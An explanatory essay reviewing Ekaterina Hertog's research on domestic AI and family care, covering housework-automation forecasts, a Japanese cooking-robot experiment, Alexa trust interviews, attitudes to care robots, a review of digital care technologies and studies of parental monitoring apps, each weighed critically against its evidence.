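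The researchers multiplied the experts' forecasts by the share of people who intended to use the technology, separately for each country, sex and age group. If 60 per cent of a group would automate their cooking, the experts' ten-year forecast of 46 per cent would fall to about 28 per cent (0.46 × 0.60). This is more realistic than assuming that everyone adopts the technology, but it probably counts some reluctance twice, because the experts had already lowered their estimates for care on the grounds that families would object.

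DomesticAI's *Work package #2* set out a more detailed test, in which people in both countries would judge scenarios that varied the cost of the technology, the task and the time saved. The Japanese half of the grant paid for an experiment of this kind on cooking robots, reported in *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan* (Omori, Nagase and Usui, 2026). In March 2022, 4,951 married people in Japan each read three scenarios about preparing meals. They could use a robot, hire a person, ask their spouse to help or do all the work themselves. The scenarios varied the price of each option and the time it would save.

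When the robot was the cheapest way to get the meal made, people were only about 15 percentage points more likely to choose it. If they had cared only about cost, they would always have chosen it in that case. Omori and colleagues treat the dislike of robots as a hidden tax on their price, and they estimate that this tax is very large for a small group of people. In their simulation, 22 to 29 per cent of people would use the robot without any subsidy, and a subsidy of two-thirds of the price would persuade only another 2 per cent. The remaining 69 to 76 per cent would refuse even with the subsidy.

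This counts against the idea that governments could free women's time by making domestic robots cheaper. But the respondents were judging a machine they had probably never seen, and people often change their minds about an appliance once their neighbours own one. They also chose individually, whereas couples would usually decide together.

### The forecasts in 2026

The experts' five-year forecast periods ended between September 2025 and June 2026, but there is little evidence of how accurate the forecasts were. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Omori and colleagues still describe domestic robots as "not yet widespread". This suggests that few homes have automated their physical chores much further, but it doesn't refute the forecast of 27 per cent. The experts counted any use of AI as automation, so both shopping apps and robots could qualify. They were also estimating how much of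 the work technology could do, not how much households would hand over.

They also answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so their forecasts are most likely to be too low for tasks that consist largely of language, such as teaching a child, for which they expected 27 per cent in five years. Cleaning and laundry depend more on progress in robotics.

New time-use diaries could show whether households have saved time. Japan has run its national survey every five years since 1976, so 2026 is a survey year. The experts' individual predictions are publicly available from the UK Data Service. Japanese wives did 246 minutes of housework a day in 2016, and a 27 per cent cut would save them about 66 minutes. In the 25 years to 2016, their daily housework fell by 37 minutes.

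## Current research on digital technology in family care

The DomesticAI forecasts focused on how much time machines could save on care. In her later studies, Hertog looks at how people relate to each other once a machine does part of the work. A mother who checks her son's location on her phone may save time, but she may also stop asking about his evening, and he may stop telling her. Time-use diaries don't record these changes, so Hertog has relied more on interviews, focus groups and other researchers' fieldwork.

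The change was gradual. Between November 2020 and July 2021, Hertog and Elizabeth Fetterolf, who took an MSc in sociology at Oxford, studied how people felt about a device in their homes. The Delphi experts were still forecasting how much housework machines could do during that time. The DomesticAI grant paid for both studies.

### Trusting Alexa but not Amazon

The device was Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which plays music and answers spoken questions. Many people distrust large technology companies but still give them personal data, a contradiction that researchers call the privacy paradox. Wadham College's *"It's not her fault!" Trusting Alexa, Not Amazon* (2022) describes three common explanations: people don't understand the risk, they accept it in return for convenience, or they feel they can't avoid it.

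The interviews gave little support to the first two. Many of the 16 users, all childless Americans in their twenties or thirties, were certain that Amazon listened to them through the device, and hardly any described weighing this against the convenience. All but one disapproved of the data collection, but they saw no way to escape it. *She's not listening they are* (Hertog and Fetterolf, 2023), a summary of their article for the journal *Convergence*, adds another explanation, that users separate the assistant from the company. They tended to call the device "she" when they praised it and "it" when they talked about Amazon. One household hated Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, but didn't dislike Alexa because of him. Some users also set limits, such as switching the device off during certain conversations.

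Hertog and Fetterolf argue that these habits help people live with their distrust but give Amazon no reason to become more trustworthy. They therefore look for a remedy in industry-wide data practices rather than individual choices.

Sixteen interviews can show how people talk about a device, but not how common such talk is. Amazon markets Alexa as a friendly woman, so users who say "she" may be repeating the advertising, though that wouldn't explain why they switch to "it" when privacy comes up. These users were also mostly deciding for themselves, whereas a carer who installs a camera or an app usually gives away somebody else's data as well.

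### Who would accept a care robot

Hertog wrote *Silicon caregivers* (2024) with Leah Ruppanner and Brendan Churchill, who study gender, work and family at the University of Melbourne. They studied care from the recipient's perspective, using answers from 13,839 people aged 20 to 59 in 28 countries to a 2017 Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey. People rated how comfortable they would be with a robot providing "services and companionship" when they were infirm or elderly, from 1 (totally uncomfortable) to 10 (totally comfortable). The average rating was 4.4.

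Men were slightly more willing than women to accept the robot. Among women, 30.9 per cent gave the lowest score and 33.5 per cent gave 6 or more, compared with 24.6 and 41.2 per cent of men. The averages, not weighted by country size, were 4.2 for women and 4.8 for men. The Oxford Internet Institute announced that men were "much more likely" to support the idea, which overstates the gap, since most men also chose 5 or less.

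The researchers then compared 207 regions. People were more comfortable with the robot where more women had jobs, and less comfortable in countries that spent more of their GDP on old age. In one version of the model, the odds of a higher comfort rating were about 15 per cent higher where women's employment was one standard deviation above average (e^0.138 ≈ 1.15), and 17 per cent lower where old-age spending was one standard deviation above average (e^−0.190 ≈ 0.83). People in richer regions were slightly less comfortable, although the researchers had expected them to be more so.

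Hertog and colleagues suggest that people don't want a robot when they can have a human carer. This is plausible, but the spending result is probably less certain than it looks, because the model treats the 207 regions as separate cases even though spending takes only 28 values, one for each country.

The data also predate the pandemic, which the researchers think may have made robots more appealing. They were collected before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation, so respondents probably pictured a very different companion than they would now. The study leaves out people over 59, who are closest to needing such care.

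### What 83 studies show about unpaid care

Hertog's most recent large publication, *The risks and opportunities of adopting digital technologies* (Hertog, Shi and Rodel, 2025), reviews research on how digital care technologies affect unpaid care. These technologies are the apps, sensors, monitors, platforms and robots that people use to look after children, older people or ill relatives. Lily Rodel is a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Lulu Shi had worked on DomesticAI, whose grant also paid for the review.

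They searched two databases for peer-reviewed papers in English whose titles or abstracts contained "digital", "technology" and "parenting", or "digital", "family", "elder" and "care". Two reviewers screened the 281 results and kept 62. The team added 21 from their own files and from further searches, for a total of 83, the oldest from 2001. Most of the research comes from rich countries. The team also included urban China, because middle-class families there can buy much the same products.

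The search was fairly narrow. It could miss a study of "older adults" that never used the word "elder", and it excluded science journals. The team chose the 21 extra papers to support points about benefits and risks, so the collection isn't a neutral sample. Many of the studies rely on small sets of interviews, which can show that a problem occurs in some families but not how many have it.

Hertog and colleagues found that families commonly use digital tools for only a few kinds of care: watching over someone, communicating and coordinating with other carers, and looking for information. None of these is physical care, which fits the Delphi experts' low forecast for physical childcare.

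The benefits are greatest where the tools bring people together. Nursery staff and parents can keep each other informed during the day, and adult children can help parents who live far away. Parents of children with unusual needs can find each other. In South Korea, small studies suggest that a companion robot called Hyodol eases loneliness among older people. It has also drawn social workers, home-care aides and relatives into their care. But the state stops paying for repairs and the phone connection after two years, and the social workers who oversee the scheme have taken on extra work.

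DomesticAI had raised the hope that machines might make domestic work more equal. Hertog and colleagues now describe the potential to share care more fairly as "largely unrealized". For example, Peng interviewed 147 mothers and fathers in urban China and found that mothers still did most of the childcare, including searching online for advice and messaging teachers. There is some evidence that men do more to keep devices running, but they may do fewer other chores in exchange. Money and skills matter too. During the pandemic, only older people who could already use a device could replace visits with calls, and the others became more isolated.

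Both relatives and companies pose risks to privacy. Some people with dementia want their families to track their location, but relatives can use the same tools to watch someone who hasn't agreed to it, and abusive partners can use them for control. Companies collect details of illnesses, habits and children's development, often from people too young or too ill to consent. Some nurseries and schools require parents to enter pick-up times, holiday plans and medical details in a private firm's app. App developers don't always know what their products collect, because they build them partly from other companies' code.

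The main danger for carers is that the work never stops. The review draws on Sun Sun Lim's concept of "transcendent parenting", in which children and schools can reach parents all day, wherever they are. The Oxford press release by Hertog and colleagues put carer burnout in its headline, but there is less evidence for burnout than for the risks to privacy. Lim studied parents, and most research on the strain of constant connection concerns paid work. The review extends both to people who care for adults because their situation is similar. This is reasonable but still needs testing.

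Care may also suffer when carers focus on what a device can count. A screen-time limit treats an hour of educational video and an hour of harmful video alike. Monitoring systems for older people usually work only inside the home, which may encourage them to stay in and so make them lonelier. Some parents move a baby into a separate room earlier because they have a monitor, and these parents sleep better but hold the child less.

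Hertog and colleagues recommend that governments write rules specifically for care technologies, help families who lack devices or skills, avoid leaving the development of these tools to the market alone, and find ways to make developers comply with the law. They also recommend that researchers involve both carers and the people they care for. Elsewhere in the review, they propose that the law class care data as sensitive, and they point out that the European Union's data protection law has special provisions for children but none for vulnerable adults.

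These recommendations are broad, and the team has no estimate of what they would cost or save. The team acknowledges that there is little research on the economics of technology in unpaid care. The only saving it cites is £1.2 billion for the National Health Service. That figure concerns formal care and comes from Lilli, a company whose monitoring product is among those in the review.

The review also has little evidence on recent AI. Its list of products includes smart speakers and companion robots but only one named chatbot, Tess, and its warning that chatbots invent facts is based on a 2024 commentary. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so this part of the review is the most likely to become outdated.

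### Whether monitoring protects children

Hertog also studies digital monitoring technologies, which let parents limit a child's screen time, block websites, see what the child does online, and track where the child goes. She wrote a discussion paper for the British Academy, *Data-Driven Parenting* (2024), with Netta Weinstein, a psychologist at the University of Reading, and Jun Zhao, an Oxford computer scientist. According to the paper, 70 per cent of British parents with children aged 3 to 17 use technology to control what their children can see online. Estimates for location tracking in the UK and the United States are around 40 to 50 per cent.

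There is little evidence on whether all this makes children safer. Most studies that find benefits measure short-term results, such as whether a tool kept a child away from unwanted content. They don't follow children long enough to show whether they later make better decisions. Even the short-term gains can be tiny. When South Korea banned young people from online games late at night, boys slept 1.5 minutes longer and girls 2.7 minutes. But this was a national law, so it is weak evidence about limits that parents set for their own child.

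Hertog and colleagues describe two risks. The first is that children who feel spied on may trust their parents less and hide more from them, for instance by going online on a friend's phone. Their parents may then know less than before while believing they know more. The second is that children who never decide for themselves when to stop or what to avoid don't learn how to. The researchers are less worried about babies and young children, who may benefit from restrictions until they can regulate themselves.

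Hertog and colleagues call these risks "pronounced" in their abstract, but the evidence for them is also limited. Several of the studies they cite for the first risk concern intrusive or controlling parents in general, not monitoring apps. For the second risk, they cite Miltuze and colleagues, who linked parental controls to compulsive internet use a year later. But parents may install controls because they already see a problem developing, and Hertog and colleagues note that children's behaviour influences how their parents monitor them. The paper's case that nobody knows whether monitoring protects children is stronger than its case that monitoring harms them.

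Their recommendations suit this uncertainty. They ask for long-term studies and a regular survey of how British families use these tools, similar to the communications regulator Ofcom's survey of children's media use. They want children to have a real say in research and policy. They also ask the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, to forbid parental control apps from collecting excessive data and to punish companies that break the rules. This is much more specific than the advice in the later review.

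Hertog, Weinstein and Victoria Nash then held seven focus groups with 16- and 17-year-olds in the UK. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the teenagers accepted location tracking more readily than online monitoring, especially when parents shared their own location too. They cared more about trust and open communication than about any technology. Pupils at private schools reported the most parental controls, but were also more likely to describe using the tools to regulate themselves. This complicates the worry about self-regulation, though choosing a limit is different from having parents impose one. The focus groups also can't show whether tracking kept anyone safer, or how younger children would feel about it.

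The Oxford Internet Institute's project on parents, *The Promise of AI in Childcare*, ran alongside this work. The Institute lists its dates as April 2024 to March 2025 and its funder as the Dieter Schwarz Stiftung, a German foundation. The project set out to compare how parents in different countries and cultures use monitoring apps and what they think of them. Its stated aim was to give the first broad view of how AI is changing childcare in different societies, which is ambitious for a twelve-month project on one kind of app.

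### The current agenda

The family research area at the Institute for Ethics in AI covers family life from childhood through couple relationships to the ties between adults and their ageing parents. Its researchers study how families negotiate the use of devices and AI assistants, how parents and children develop digital skills, and how support from relatives affects the risks young people face online. They pay special attention to groups that others often overlook, such as children in care, and Hertog has a new project on care-experienced children. She is also developing a wider research programme on digital technologies in childcare.

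Her collaborators are working on related questions. Zhao leads the Children's Agency in the Age of AI project, funded by UK Research and Innovation, according to Oxford CCAI's *Celebrating Safer Internet Day 11 February 2025* (2025). Weinstein, Przybylski and Legate (2026), in *Parents' views about teens and tech*, compare parents who see technology mainly as a threat with parents who trust teenagers to learn to manage it, and argue that parents gain more from trust.

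### Arguments in the press

Hertog has also discussed these questions for a general audience, including in a 2024 BBC Ideas film with Weinstein about monitoring apps. In 2025 *The Washington Post* published an article on AI apps that plan meals and organize family calendars, which the Daily Herald also ran as *Tired of meal planning or nagging your spouse?* The Institute for Ethics in AI credits Hertog with writing the article, but she appears in it only as a quoted expert. She argued that such apps may be efficient but don't change the inequality between men and women at home: "What often happens is that women start managing another thing." She also said that people think less critically about privacy when they use technology at home.

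Users in the same article were more positive. Brit Kwait, a mother of three in Chicago, estimated that a meal-planning app saved her up to five hours a week. Danielle Lovell, in Vancouver, felt less overwhelmed with an app for the family's calendars and tasks. Her husband does the cooking and meal planning, while she runs what she calls the family's "digital brain". Her account partly supports Hertog, since the app became one more thing for her to manage.

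Hertog (2026) applied the review to government policy in *Digital care tech's double edge for unpaid carers*, an article for the British trade publication *Digital Health*. From 2023 to 2025 the Accelerating Reform Fund spent £42.6 million on new approaches to adult social care in England, including online support for unpaid carers. The official evaluation found that younger and more able carers took up the new tools fastest. Hertog warned that this could widen the gap between them and older, more isolated carers. She also criticised the evaluation for measuring only short-term results. She argued that if technology wears carers out or damages their relationships, the state will have to provide the care they no longer can.

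In a comment below the article, a reader with 25 years' experience in care technology complained that such articles call for action without explaining who should act, what they should do or whether anyone can afford it. The reader saw no harm in younger carers benefiting first, and noted that charities such as Age UK already train older people to use technology. The reader works with DHACA, a digital health network that the government agency Innovate UK set up in 2013. In 2017 DHACA and Carers UK ran focus groups for the health department. The carers knew little about the available tools but became enthusiastic once they understood them, and nobody mentioned increased pressure.

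The complaint about vagueness is fair, because Hertog doesn't name a body to write the new rules or estimate their cost. The focus groups are weaker evidence against her, because carers who have only just learned about a tool can't yet know whether it will wear them down. Researchers would have to follow the same carers for several years to find out.
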